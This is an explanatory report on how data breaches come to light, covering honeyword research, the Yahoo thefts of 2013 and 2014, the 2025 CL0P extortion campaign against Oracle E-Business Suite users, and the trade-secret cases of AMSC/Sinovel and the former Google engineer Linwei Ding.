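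In the version they recommend, the database holds 20 hashes for each user, 19 of them false. The login server has no record of which hash is genuine. A separate, well-protected computer, the "honeychecker", stores only the genuine hash's position in the list, say the seventh. When someone enters a password that matches the seventh hash, they get in as usual. If it matches the twelfth, the honeychecker raises an alarm, because the user has never seen that password and the most likely way to learn it is to steal the database and crack the hashes. A thief who cannot tell the 20 apart has a 5% chance of choosing the right one. The chance of getting into three accounts without an alarm is 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

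Honeywords reveal a breach only if the thief tries them on the site that lost the data. A thief can instead try all 20 passwords on the same person's accounts elsewhere, and the one that works is probably genuine. Some later designs have other sites check for honeywords too. Wang and Reiter note that neither honeywords nor honey accounts help when a thief has tricked a user into revealing the real password.

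Huang, Bauer and Reiter (2023), in *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy*, studied a thief who already has some of the user's passwords from other breaches. They used a leaked collection covering about 196 million people, nearly half of whom had reused a password. If a user's other passwords are "bike123" and "bike1234", the thief can guess which of 20 candidates is the real password, unless the other 19, the honeywords, resemble it. But if they do, anyone who knows the real password can guess some of the honeywords and set off a false alarm on purpose.

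Huang and colleagues measured missed thieves and false alarms with 19 honeywords per user. Ideally, a thief would get into an account unnoticed 5% of the time, and a troublemaker who knew the real password and had 1,000 guesses would almost never cause a false alarm. The method that caught the most thieves still missed 54% of them, and the troublemaker caused a false alarm 89% of the time. Every method that brought false alarms close to zero missed more than 81% of thieves. Using 99 honeywords reduced the misses slightly but made false alarms considerably more common.

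These rates are for a single account, and a thief who breaks into many is more likely to set off an alarm. But the thief can start with the roughly 43% of users who had a password on the list that exactly matched one of their known passwords. With the best method, the thief gets into each of these accounts unnoticed about 93% of the time, so if the attempts are independent, the chance of getting into 100 of them without an alarm is 0.93^100, or less than one in a thousand. With most other methods, the chance per account is close to 100%, and the thief could go on for a long time. Honeywords can therefore expose bulk misuse, but only with a method that lets almost any troublemaker fake a breach.

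Das and Kundu (2025) report in *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* that no major login platform had adopted honeywords by 2025, although companies including IBM had patented related ideas. They blame the lack of a standard way to add honeywords to existing login software, false alarms from typing errors and autocorrect, and the absence of any published large-scale trial. They also wonder how useful honeywords will be once people log in without passwords.

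Some other decoys are in everyday use. Canarytokens, an online service that *PHANTOM* (2026) mentions, supplies links and documents that alert their owner when someone opens them. Such a document can expose a thief who only looks at the stolen files, unless the thief opens it on a computer without an internet connection.

*Making the Memorable Unguessable*, a 2026 paper by Adjei and Vargas Martin, describes a scheme in which software builds 20 candidate passwords from fragments of a user's personal information. The user picks one, and the other 19 become the honeywords. Because all 20 come from the same process, attackers who knew the method did only slightly better than chance at finding the real one. However, users may later misremember their password and type one of the other 19, which would set off a false alarm. The tests also left out attackers who have the user's passwords from other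 sites. Huang and colleagues had found the earlier methods very weak against such attackers.

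## Yahoo, 2013–2016: stolen accounts offered for sale

Tripwire found hardly any sign that thieves were selling data from the sites it studied, but a sale did expose the largest known theft of user accounts. Thieves copied the user database of Yahoo, an American web portal and email provider, in August 2013. The company found out in November 2016, after criminals had begun selling copies. A hacker working with Russian intelligence officers also stole at least part of the database in late 2014. Yahoo's security staff knew about this second theft within days, but the company did not announce it for 21 months.

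### The 2013 theft comes to light

Goel and Perlroth report in *Hacked Yahoo! data is for sale on dark web* that the 2013 thieves took names, birth dates, phone numbers and weakly protected passwords. They also took the security questions and backup email addresses that people use to reset a lost password. Nobody has established what the thieves did with the data for the next three years.

Andrew Komarov of InfoArmor, an Arizona security firm, monitored criminal sellers and said that a group based in Eastern Europe quietly began offering the whole database in August 2016. He counted three buyers, who paid about $300,000 each, according to *Hacked Yahoo Data Is for Sale on Dark Web* (2016), Fordham University's copy of the same New York Times story. Two were known spammers, and the third seemed more interested in espionage. IBTimes Australia's *Hackers Actively Sell Complete Yahoo Database*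 reports that a second security firm, Hold Security, confirmed that hackers were trying to sell Yahoo records in October for about $200,000.

Komarov told MeriTalk that the group had passed the full database to an intermediary to sell, and that it was not on any underground forum or marketplace. Anyone who searched only the public listings would have missed it.

The third buyer wanted proof that the data was authentic and asked about ten American and foreign government officials, IBTimes UK reported. That request worried Komarov, and in late October he contacted police in the United States and Britain, who alerted Yahoo, according to The Washington Times (2016). InfoArmor had not gone to Yahoo directly because its staff feared that the company would dismiss the report or try to bury it, according to The Register's *FYI!* (2016).

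On 7 November 2016 law enforcement began sharing the files with Yahoo. According to Yahoo's quarterly filing that month, the authorities said the data came from a hacker who claimed it was Yahoo's. However, *Stolen Yahoo data includes government employee information*, a Bloomberg story in Employee Benefit News, reports that Komarov found the database and gave it to the government, which then alerted Yahoo. The two versions are compatible if Komarov's copy came from the sellers, but Yahoo's public statements don't name him. The sale therefore probably led to the warning, though the company's own documents don't prove it.

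Outside experts concluded that the files appeared to be genuine and that someone had stolen data on more than a billion accounts in August 2013, according to Yahoo's *Notice of Data Breach* (2016). The stolen passwords are consistent with that date. They were hashed with MD5, which is quick to compute and so makes passwords relatively easy to guess. Yahoo began replacing MD5 with a stronger method, bcrypt, in the summer of 2013, and most of the passwords stolen in 2014 were bcrypt hashes.

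Yahoo announced the theft on 14 December 2016, five weeks after receiving the first files. It never identified the intrusion, even though it now knew which month to examine.

The count later tripled, again because of an outsider. The telecommunications company Verizon bought Yahoo's main business in June 2017 and then received new information from a third party. After the forensic experts who had worked for Yahoo reviewed it, Verizon concluded that the thieves had taken data on all of the roughly three billion accounts that existed in 2013, as its chief privacy officer told a Senate committee (Zacharia (2017)). Yahoo began notifying the additional users on 3 October. Yahoo's investigators had no known intrusion to examine, so they had to rely heavily on data from outsiders, which may be why the first figure was so low.

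### How an offer for sale becomes a warning

The shop that sold the cards stolen from Target hid the merchant's name, but a seller of stolen accounts usually advertises the company they came from, because the name attracts buyers. The advertisement identifies the source if it is true, but sellers profit from exaggeration, so somebody has to check the claim.

Buyers also cannot easily tell whether the data is real, so a seller typically offers a sample or looks up a few records on request. A researcher or journalist who obtains the sample can compare it with real accounts and then ask the company about it. The company can check more thoroughly, because it can compare the records with its own database, including any old backups it has kept.

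Journalists went through these steps with another offer of Yahoo data in the summer of 2016. A seller known as "Peace" wanted $1,800 for 200 million accounts, supposedly from 2012, according to Snopes' *Millions of Yahoo Accounts Passwords Stolen* (2016). The technology site Motherboard obtained 5,000 records and tried about two dozen of the usernames on Yahoo's login page, which let a visitor continue only if it recognised the address. Most belonged to real accounts. But Motherboard, quoted in emptywheel's *Yahoo's Three Hacks* (2016), warned that the seller might have assembled the data from other companies' leaks. The magazine WIRED had also received a sample, and when it sent messages to the addresses, half were invalid.

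Neither test could show whether the list was genuine. Many other websites' databases contain Yahoo addresses, so a list compiled from those would also include many real accounts. Dead addresses are weak evidence of a fake, since some people would have closed their accounts between 2012 and 2016.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the choice of test matters so much. Suppose that 90% of the addresses in a genuine copy of Yahoo's database still work, against 85% in a list compiled from other leaks. If a tester tries 24 addresses and all of them work, that result is only (0.90/0.85)^24, or about four, times as likely with the genuine copy. Now suppose the tester asks users about a detail that they gave to Yahoo and rarely to anyone else, such as the answer to an odd security question. If the detail is right for 90% of people in a genuine copy and 5% in a compiled list, five correct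 answers out of five are (0.90/0.05)^5, or nearly 1.9 million, times as likely with the genuine copy. (Both results assume that the individual checks are independent.)

Even a working password would be weaker evidence of a breach at Yahoo than it seems, because its owner may have used it on other sites too. Logging in to a stranger's account is also usually illegal, which is one reason journalists check only usernames.

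Sellers make stolen data harder to trace by copying from each other. InfoArmor's *Yahoo Data Breach Investigation* says Peace proposed a partnership to a Russian-speaking seller called tessa88 in May 2016, and then resold databases that tessa88 had offered first. According to IBTimes Australia, the group that sold the full Yahoo database sometimes merged its stolen records into one master database. A buyer of such a database may have real records from several companies, labeled as coming from only one. If an outsider then warns that company, its staff may search for a break-in that never happened, while the companies that did lose data are not warned.

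In late July 2016, Yahoo and an outside expert investigated a hacker's claim to have its data but could not substantiate it. The company did not name the hacker, but the timing suggests it was Peace. Such a claim gives a company reason to investigate but may not reveal a breach.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes servers and networking equipment, faced a similar claim in January 2025. A seller using the name IntelBroker offered what he said were the company's source code and other internal files. The company told reporters that it had learned of the claims on 16 January, disabled related credentials and begun investigating whether the claims were valid. It said it had found no evidence that customer information was involved. The company did not confirm that the seller had the files. It also did not say who first noticed the offer, so the case is hard to classify as self-detection or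 external notification.

### Why a sale may come years after the theft

The cards stolen from Target were on sale within weeks, but the first known sale of Yahoo's database came three years after the theft. This may be partly because Yahoo's data stays useful for longer. A bank can cancel a card in minutes, while a birth date never changes and a backup email address may last for decades. Yahoo's accounts were also far cheaper. At $300,000 for a billion accounts, each cost three hundredths of a cent, so a single Target card cost about as much as 100,000 Yahoo accounts.

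A sale also makes discovery more likely, since every buyer gets a complete copy and can resell it or use it carelessly. Discovery costs the seller money. Fordham University reports that the price of the Yahoo database fell after Yahoo reset passwords. A thief who can earn money from a database privately, for example by sending spam, therefore has reason to delay selling it until that income declines. Threatpost reports that the group's customers were mainly spammers, but it is not known whether its members had used the Yahoo data in this way themselves.

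The delay may also have been shorter than it appears. Komarov first noticed an offer in August 2016, but people he wasn't watching could have sold the data to each other earlier. The group could also have acquired the database from someone else shortly before offering it. InfoArmor blamed the group for the break-in itself, but Yahoo never found the intrusion and so could not confirm this.

### What Yahoo knew about the 2014 theft

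The culprit in the second theft is better documented. In March 2017 American prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and two hackers. One of the hackers, Alexsey Belan, had been arrested in Europe in June 2013 at America's request, but escaped to Russia. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers and Their Criminal Conspirators*, the officers used him to get into Yahoo's network instead of detaining him, and he copied at least part of the user database in November and December 2014.

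Within days of the December 2014 intrusion, Yahoo's security team learned that Russian hackers had taken what it called the company's "crown jewels", including usernames, email addresses and phone numbers, according to the SEC (2018), the American financial regulator. An independent committee of Yahoo's board similarly concluded that, as of that month, the team understood that the attacker had copied backup files of the user database out of the network. Yahoo published the committee's finding in its annual report for 2016 (*Form 10-K*).

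Yahoo's senior executives and lawyers knew in late 2014 that a state-sponsored attacker had misused an internal account-management tool to enter certain accounts. The company consulted law enforcement and notified 26 users the attacker had specifically targeted. But the committee could not establish how clearly anyone had told people outside the security team about the stolen backups. It found that the lawyers had enough information to justify a much fuller inquiry but did not pursue one. It did not conclude that anyone had deliberately suppressed the facts.

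Marissa Mayer, Yahoo's chief executive at the time, later told the Senate that the company had promptly reported the attack and notified the users it then understood to be directly affected (Mayer (2017), in *Prepared Statement of Marissa Mayer*). Her account is compatible with the committee's findings, but it omits that the security team knew backups had been copied. Yahoo eventually announced on 22 September 2016 that the theft affected about 500 million accounts. In 2018, its successor company paid a $35 million penalty to settle the SEC's charge that Yahoo had misled investors by not disclosing the theft.

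The hacker's unsubstantiated claim of July 2016 may have hastened Yahoo's announcement of the 2014 theft. Yahoo was already reviewing its network security when it investigated the claim. It then intensified the review, including another look at the state-sponsored attacker's access in 2014, and later announced the theft. Yahoo described this sequence in its November filing but did not state outright that the claim prompted the closer look. If it did, the claim led Yahoo to disclose a theft unrelated to the hacker's data, which may have been worthless.

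The 2014 theft still counts as a breach that Yahoo detected itself, because its security team understood at the time that an attacker had taken the files, whereas Target's staff dismissed their alerts. Yahoo then failed to properly investigate or disclose the theft.

### Why different people noticed the two thefts

| | August 2013 theft | Late 2014 theft |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts affected | All of about 3 billion | About 500 million |
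| Who took the data | Unconfirmed; InfoArmor blames a criminal group | A hacker working with Russian intelligence officers |
| Known use | At least three reported sales | Access to users' accounts |
| Who noticed | Outsiders, who warned Yahoo through law enforcement | Yahoo's security staff |
| Time from theft to Yahoo's discovery | About 39 months | Days |
| Time from discovery to announcement | About 5 weeks | About 21 months |

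The Russian officers apparently did not need to sell the data, because they could use it to read people's email. The database contained information needed to forge *cookies*, the small files a website uses to recognise a browser that has already logged in. An intruder with a forged cookie can open an account without its password. Yahoo's investigators believed that intruders had used or taken forged cookies for about 32 million accounts in 2015 and 2016, and they linked some of this activity to the attacker behind the 2014 theft. According to the committee, the security team knew about some cookie forgery while it was happening.

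The spies had used the stolen data in a way Yahoo could observe, because a forged cookie works only when someone presents it to Yahoo's servers. If they had only searched their copy of the database for names and phone numbers, they could have done so on their own computers, leaving no such trace for Yahoo to find. Yahoo's staff had already discovered the copying in 2014 by other means, but the company has not published what first alerted them.

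Yahoo made no comparable discovery of the 2013 theft on its own. Its experts could not find the break-in even when they had the stolen records and an estimate of the month it happened. If the sellers had kept the database to themselves, Yahoo would probably not have learned of the theft until much later, and perhaps never.

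## Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025: attackers announce the theft to demand payment

Extortion is the one use of stolen data that requires the thief to tell the victim. An extortionist offers to delete the stolen files, or at least not to publish them, in return for money, and no company pays for that until it believes someone has its files. The people who sold Yahoo's database to third parties, by contrast, were better off while Yahoo knew nothing.

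When the thief demands payment, no bank has to notice a strange charge or work out where a card number leaked, because the thief knows whose files they are and writes to the owner. But the thief may wait to make a demand, or never make one. In 2025, attackers who stole data from users of Oracle's E-Business Suite kept quiet for at least seven weeks after they began.

### From the first theft to the first email

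Oracle's E-Business Suite is software that organisations use to manage their finances, staff records and payments to suppliers. Google and its subsidiary Mandiant describe attacks on Oracle's customers in *Oracle E-Business Suite Zero-Day Exploited in Widespread Extortion Campaign* (Ukhanov, Stark and colleagues, 2025). The earliest sign they report is suspicious traffic to a customer's server on 10 July 2025, which may have been an attempt to break in, though they could not confirm that. By 9 August attackers were exploiting a zero-day, a flaw for which the software's maker has no fix yet, and they copied a large amount of data from some customers.

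On 29 September, executives at many organisations began receiving emails about the theft. The senders used the name CL0P (also written Clop), the name of a website where extortionists have published victims' files since 2020. The first emails came 81 days after the suspicious traffic in July and 51 days after the earliest exploitation that Google is fairly sure of. Google did not attribute the campaign to a particular group because more than one has used the CL0P name.

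To get past spam filters, which are more likely to let through mail from real accounts, the senders used hundreds, perhaps thousands, of hijacked email accounts at unrelated organisations. To be believed, they gave contact addresses that had appeared on the CL0P website since at least May, and they sent several victims genuine lists of files from the victims' own servers. The emails did not include a price, which extortionists usually reveal only after the victim replies. The security firm Halcyon knew of demands of up to $50 million, according to CyberScoop's *Hitachi subsidiary GlobalLogic impacted by Clop’s attack spree on Oracle customers*.

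CyberScoop reports that researchers did not know about the attacks until the emails arrived. Even then, according to TechRadar's *Google researchers say Oracle EBR hackers have hit dozens of organizations*, some early reports suggested that the senders might be bluffing. On 2 October Oracle's chief security officer acknowledged that some customers had received extortion emails. CRN's *Oracle: Unpatched Vulnerabilities Behind E-Business Data Extortion Attacks* reports that he linked the emails to flaws Oracle had fixed in July. Those flaws were at best part of the explanation. Two days later Oracle issued an emergency fix for a new flaw, thanked the security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike for their help, and listed traces that customers could look for on their own servers.

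The attackers exploited the software for 51 days before telling anyone, and Oracle released an emergency fix five days after they did. A thief who is using the same flaw against a hundred organisations has a strong reason to delay the first demand, because sending it will probably soon end their access to all of them. With only one victim, a thief can send the demand as soon as the files are copied. Ukhanov and colleagues likewise conclude that the delay almost certainly made the campaign more damaging, because it let the attackers steal from many organisations without alerting defenders.

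Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) traces CL0P's plan back nearly five years. CL0P buys a zero-day in widely used software, steals from as many organisations as it can before anyone notices, and extorts each of them separately.

### How five victims found out

The table gives dates from the victims' own notices and filings, or from press reports of them.

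| Organisation | Period of the intrusion or theft | When it found out | What first alerted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | 10 July to 22 August | 29 September | A message from the attackers |
| Cox Enterprises | 9 to 14 August | 29 September | Not stated, but probably an email from the attackers |
| GlobalLogic | 10 July to 20 August | 9 October | Its own investigation, after Oracle's alert |
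| University of Phoenix | 13 to 22 August | 21 November | Not stated, but the attackers had already named it online |
| Barts Health | August | November | The publication of its files |

The newspaper is the clearest case of adversary notification. In The Washington Post's *Notice of Data Security Incident/Breach*, sent to people whose data the attackers took, the company explains that a "bad actor" contacted it and that it investigated in response. CyberScoop reports that the company's filing in Maine dates this contact to 29 September, the day the emails began. (In a later letter, The Washington Post puts it in October.)

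Cox Enterprises, an American conglomerate, is harder to classify. In its *Notice of Data Breach*, Cox Enterprises (2025) writes that it "became aware of suspicious activity" on 29 September, without explaining how. Its staff probably didn't spot the theft themselves, because it had ended more than six weeks earlier and 29 September was also the day the attackers began writing to executives. But someone who read only the notice might reasonably record the case as self-detection.

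GlobalLogic, a software company owned by Hitachi, told employees that it began investigating as soon as it learned of the flaw from Oracle's alert of 4 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GlobalLogic Becomes Latest Cl0p Victim After Oracle EBS Attack*. Its entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* gives 9 October as the date of discovery and 10,471 as the number of people affected. The company did not say whether the attackers had contacted it. If they had not, this was self-detection, because Oracle had warned customers only about a flaw, not about a break-in at GlobalLogic. But the extortion still led to it indirectly, because Oracle was responding to emails that other customers had received. Without those emails, GlobalLogic would have had no special reason to look that week.

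Barts Health, a hospital trust in London, says in its *Cl0p cyberattack update* that it had no indication its data was at risk until November, when the attackers posted files from a database of invoices on the dark web, a part of the internet that people can reach only with special software. Oracle's alert had been public for weeks by then. The trust does not mention a demand or say who noticed the files. If a security firm or the police saw them and told the trust, the case would count as external notification, even though the attackers had deliberately put the files where people would find them.

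The University of Phoenix, an American for-profit university, has a similar gap in its account. Its *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2025) gives the date on which it learned of a possible incident but not how it found out. The Record's *University of Phoenix says 'numerous individuals' impacted by Oracle EBS breach* reports that the attackers listed the university on their website about two weeks before it told investors on 2 December. That would put the listing a few days before the university says it found out. SiliconANGLE (2025) states outright that the university detected the breach only after the listing. The theft affected nearly 3.5 million people.

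Evidence could also have been lost while the attackers waited. The university found out about the theft 91 days after it ended, so if it had kept its logs for only the standard 90 days, the last logs covering the theft would have expired the day before it found out. The university could still date the theft, so it must have had longer logs or other records. Many victims would have much less evidence to examine if a thief waited a year, and no reason to look for it if the thief never made a demand.

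The dates in such filings also deserve some caution. The Washington Post and GlobalLogic both say their intrusions began on 10 July, the day of the traffic that Google could not interpret. They may have found evidence that Google lacked when it published its account, or they may have adopted the earliest date Google had mentioned, to be safe.

### Why encryption gives an attack away

Ransomware attackers scramble a victim's files with a key that only they hold, and often steal copies as well. In Mandiant's 2025 ransomware cases, the attacker was the first to tell the victim 44% of the time, compared with 14% across all its investigations. Victims found the attack themselves in 41% of the ransomware cases (52% across all investigations), and another outsider warned them in the remaining 15% (34% across all investigations).

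When attackers encrypt files, staff can't open their documents, systems that depend on those files stop working, and the attackers usually leave a note explaining how to pay. The Washington Post and GlobalLogic suffered only theft, so they presumably went on running their finances and staff records in the same software throughout August and September.

The 41% may include victims who caught the intruder before any encryption started, as well as victims whose staff noticed the attack only when systems failed, before anyone read a ransom note. Mandiant does not publish a breakdown.

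An attacker who plans to encrypt files also has reason to hurry, because he has nothing to ransom if the victim finds him and throws him out first. An attacker who has already copied the files can leave the network and wait as long as he likes. This may be why the median dwell time in Mandiant's 2025 cases was only seven days when the attacker notified the victim, while the Oracle attackers took more than seven weeks to send their first emails.

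However, ransomware is probably not behind most adversary notifications. According to an article on longform.social about *M-Trends 2026*, ransomware accounted for 13% of Mandiant's investigations, and extortion of any kind appeared in 23%. If attackers were the first to tell the victim in 44% of the ransomware cases, ransomware cases with adversary notification make up about 6% of all investigations (0.13 × 0.44 = 0.057). Adversary notification occurred in 14% of all investigations, which leaves about 8% without ransomware. Presumably these were mostly thefts followed by a demand, like the one at The Washington Post.

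A single campaign may account for many of them. The malicious program Mandiant encountered most often in 2025 was one Google had found in the Oracle attacks.

The same figures show that extortionists are often not the first to reveal an intrusion. Even if every adversary notification came from an extortion case, attackers would have been first in at most 14 of every 23 such cases, or about 61%. In the rest, the victim or another outsider had already found the intrusion.

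### What the attackers leave out

Extortionists want payment, so they gain by making a theft sound worse than it was. After the attackers named Envoy Air, an airline owned by American Airlines, on their website, the company confirmed that they had got into its Oracle software. It said they had taken no sensitive or customer data, only a limited amount of business information and contact details, CyberScoop reports. The airline has reason to play down the loss, so neither side's account is conclusive, but a company that believed the attackers without checking could pay millions for files of little value.

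Even a truthful demand may be vague. The Washington Post learned from the message that someone claimed to have been in its Oracle software, but it still had to work out whose information had been taken. By November it had identified nearly 10,000 current and former employees and contractors. A deeper review found more people and ended on 10 June 2026, more than eight months after the attackers first made contact.

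Attackers may also write to only some of their victims. Writing a demand takes little effort, but negotiating takes time, and an organisation with no money or no embarrassing files may not be worth it. This is one reason the number of victims is uncertain. CL0P's website listed almost 30 in early November, and OODA Loop's *Cox Confirms Oracle EBS Hack as Cybercriminals Name 100 Alleged Victims* reports more than 100 later that month. According to The Record, the group claims to have robbed hundreds of companies. Nobody has published an independent count of the organisations that lost data, so the share that received an email is unknown.

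A victim that pays may never appear on the attackers' website, because the attackers offer not to publish in exchange for payment. Comparitech's *GlobalLogic notifies 10,000+ people of data breach* noted that GlobalLogic was not listed there, and that nobody outside knew whether it had received a demand or paid one. The company disclosed the breach anyway. If the stolen files contain no personal information and no other rule requires disclosure, paying can keep the theft secret from everyone except the victim and the thief. The victim still cannot check that the thief has deleted every copy.

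Adversary notification also depends on extortion being profitable. Groups using the CL0P name keep repeating these campaigns, so Ukhanov and colleagues believe the groups almost certainly consider them a success. Coveware, which helps companies respond to such attacks, thinks the campaigns are becoming less effective. If Coveware is right and fewer victims pay, some thieves may stop stealing this kind of data. Others may sell it or use it quietly, and their victims would have to wait for somebody else to notice.

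### Whether attackers should count as outsiders

The share of breaches "discovered by outsiders" can be much higher if attackers count as outsiders. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, counting them would raise the share from 34% to 48% overall, and from 15% to 59% in ransomware cases.

Combining adversary notifications with those from other outsiders exaggerates how good outsiders are at finding breaches. To discover the theft at Neiman Marcus, MasterCard had to see fraud and trace it to a single retailer. The attacker's email to The Washington Post would have arrived even if no outsider had detected anything. The email is still evidence that victims often learn of a theft because the thief does something with the data. But some adversary notifications don't support that claim, since a ransomware attacker can encrypt files and demand money without stealing anything.

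Keeping the categories separate only partly solves the problem, because extortion also leads to discoveries that are counted under outsiders or victims, as perhaps happened at Barts Health and GlobalLogic. Mandiant's figures for both groups may include such cases, and Mandiant has not published how many.

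## Trade secrets that surfaced in a turbine and in a start-up pitch

A company that loses its designs or source code to a rival may be the first to recognise them in the rival's product. This counts as self-detection, but like a bank's warning about card fraud, it depends on someone using the stolen data. American Superconductor (AMSC), a Massachusetts maker of wind turbine control systems, discovered a theft this way in 2011. The case of Linwei Ding, an engineer who copied Google's plans for AI supercomputers, is less clear-cut, because Google found the copying when it investigated him after hearing from an outsider that he had pitched a start-up to investors in Beijing.

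### A turbine that kept turning

AMSC's software regulates the flow of electricity from a wind turbine to the grid. Its largest customer was Sinovel, a Chinese turbine maker that provided about three-quarters of AMSC's revenue, according to GBH, a Boston public broadcaster. IEEE Spectrum's *Chinese Wind Company Charged With Corporate Espionage* reports that in March 2011 Sinovel rejected a shipment of components and broke off business with AMSC, giving ambiguous reasons.

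The theft took place in the same month. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*, which summarises the trial evidence, Sinovel persuaded Dejan Karabasevic, who ran automation engineering at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, to change employers and bring the technology with him. On 7 March he secretly downloaded source code from an AMSC computer in Wisconsin to one in Klagenfurt. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, and it is much easier to understand or alter than the compiled version that machines run. With it, Sinovel could adapt the software and install it in as many turbines as it liked, without paying AMSC the more than $800 million it had agreed to spend.

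In June, a Sinovel turbine in China kept running when AMSC's software was programmed to shut it down, Bloomberg Businessweek reported the following year. An inspection found that the turbine contained software AMSC had not yet released.

The software was an unreleased version that no longer shut down as designed, which was hard to explain innocently. A released version would have proved little, because Sinovel was a customer and its turbines normally ran AMSC's software. Even if AMSC had lent Sinovel an early copy to try, an ordinary customer should not have been able to change how it worked.

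AMSC also needed only one turbine to trace the theft, whereas banks have to compare many cards. Unlike a card number, software contains thousands of arbitrary choices. Two teams writing programs for the same job will order the steps differently, store their data differently and make different mistakes. Much of this survives in the compiled version, so the people who wrote a program can often recognise a copy.

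Victims have to see their stolen data before they can recognize it. AMSC's engineers had access to the turbine in China, but they might never have examined its software if Sinovel had kept it on machines that only its own staff could open. But Sinovel also installed software compiled from the stolen code in several turbines in Massachusetts, AMSC's home state, and the American builders of those turbines helped the investigation.

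### What the turbine could not show

The turbine was evidence that Sinovel had the code, but not of how Sinovel had got it. AMSC was fairly sure nobody at Sinovel could have broken its encryption, so it looked for a leak among its own staff. Its chief executive, Daniel McGahn, told GBH that the company considered who had the access, motive and ability, then who had travelled to China, which left one person.

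The date and route of the download came out later, presumably from computer records, because inspecting a turbine could not have revealed them. Prosecutors also had Karabasevic's Skype messages, and their indictment alleged that Sinovel had offered him a contract worth $1.7 million. He pleaded guilty in an Austrian court. Sinovel argued that there was no evidence he had taken the code without authorisation and that AMSC had not protected it properly. The software in the turbines could not show whether he had authorisation, because an authorised copy would have looked the same.

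A jury in Wisconsin convicted Sinovel in January 2018. Later that year the court found that AMSC had lost more than $550 million and imposed the maximum fine of $1.5 million. Sinovel also agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, about a tenth of that loss.

AMSC discovered the theft about three months after the download, compared with 39 months for Yahoo, but Sinovel had already stopped buying. When a thief wants to replace a supplier, much of the damage happens as soon as the copy works. AMSC's quarterly revenue fell from more than $100 million to $9 million.

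AMSC might have found nothing if Sinovel had not used the code. So a rise in Mandiant's figure for self-detection doesn't necessarily mean that victims depend less on what thieves do with the data to discover a breach.

### Nineteen months of copying at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The files he took described Google's own AI chips, the machines that hold them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They did not include model weights, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which expanded the charges against him.

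The table combines dates from that document with trial evidence reported by The Wire China, a news magazine. Google learned of three of the four events at about the same time.

| Date | What Ding did | When Google found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Uploaded the first 129 files to a personal account | About 29 December 2023 | 587 days |
| 2 May 2023 | Made the last of these uploads | About 29 December 2023 | 241 days |
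| 24 November 2023 | Presented his start-up to investors in Beijing | About 29 December 2023 | 35 days |
| 2 December 2023 | Uploaded 66 more files to a second account | By 8 December 2023 | At most 6 days |

Ding copied text and images from Google's documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. Google's monitoring software relied partly on information attached to a document, such as its author or the internal folder it came from, and copying removed that information. A member of Google's security team testified that this made the transfers harder to spot.

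The volume of ordinary activity also hid Ding's uploads. Google's software records about six million uploads and downloads from company devices a day, so even his 129 files on the first day would have been about one in 46,500. Opening the originals was not necessarily suspicious either. His lawyers said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could read many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

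Google noticed the 2 December upload on its own. Some of the 66 files contained information about employees, and the security team worried that Ding might be planning to leave and recruit his colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said he had no other job and wanted the files as a record of his work. He signed a statement that he had deleted all confidential information he held, and the investigator closed the case.

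During the call, Ding was in China, where it was one in the morning. Google had a system that compared the location of an employee's computer with the building where the employee's badge had last opened a door. Ding had asked a former intern to scan his badge while he was away, and the intern did so on 4, 6 and 8 December. The scans should have produced the kind of mismatch the system was meant to detect, but Google did not flag it.

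Target's staff had also looked at a warning and decided not to pursue it, but their alerts concerned the major theft. Google's staff had caught a separate, much smaller transfer. They could have found the earlier uploads by searching the same employee's history, as they did three weeks later.

### What the pitch revealed

Ding presented at an event run by MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that trains and funds start-ups. His company, Zhisuan, proposed to build software that would join thousands of AI chips into a supercomputer. On one slide, he said he was among fewer than ten people in the world who could build such a system. On another, he claimed credit for Google's platform and promised to "replicate and upgrade it" for Chinese conditions. The next day MiraclePlus published a summary of the pitch that also mentioned his work at Google.

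Ding had taken the documents out using a method that removed the details identifying them as Google's. But he had to mention Google to raise money, because his experience there was the main reason to believe that a new company with a handful of staff could build a supercomputer. The people who sold Yahoo's database similarly named its source to make their offer credible.

An outsider, who has not been publicly identified, told Google about the presentation at the end of December. Google suspended Ding's network access within about an hour, then searched his activity history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Ding had resigned on 26 December and had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before he was due to fly.

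On the public evidence, the tip concerned only the presentation. It showed that a Google engineer was secretly running a Chinese start-up and promising to reproduce Google's system, but not that he had copied any files. An engineer can take a great deal of knowledge to a new employer without taking any documents. When the chairman of another Chinese start-up asked about confidentiality in 2022, Ding replied that Google's documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job.

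Google could prove the copying from its logs only because it had kept them long enough. The last of the main uploads was already 241 days old when the tip arrived. If Google had deleted its logs after 90 days, as is usual, its search might have found little beyond the 66 files it already knew about. The FBI later found the documents in Ding's personal account, but without the logs it would have had much less reason to ask a court for access.

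The known size of the theft also grew during the investigation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleged the theft of more than 500 files, and the expanded version a year later alleged more than 1,000. By the trial, the government counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

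The case is closest to external notification, because an outsider's message led Google to the theft, though the outsider may not have known about it.

### Whether Ding used the files

The pitch is a less certain case of downstream misuse. Prosecutors told the jury that the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process". His lawyers replied that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. He downloaded the documents to his own computer in December 2023, but The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent them to anyone or opened them after uploading them to his personal account. The judge later found that he had never used them to build a product, according to a defence filing summarised in MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

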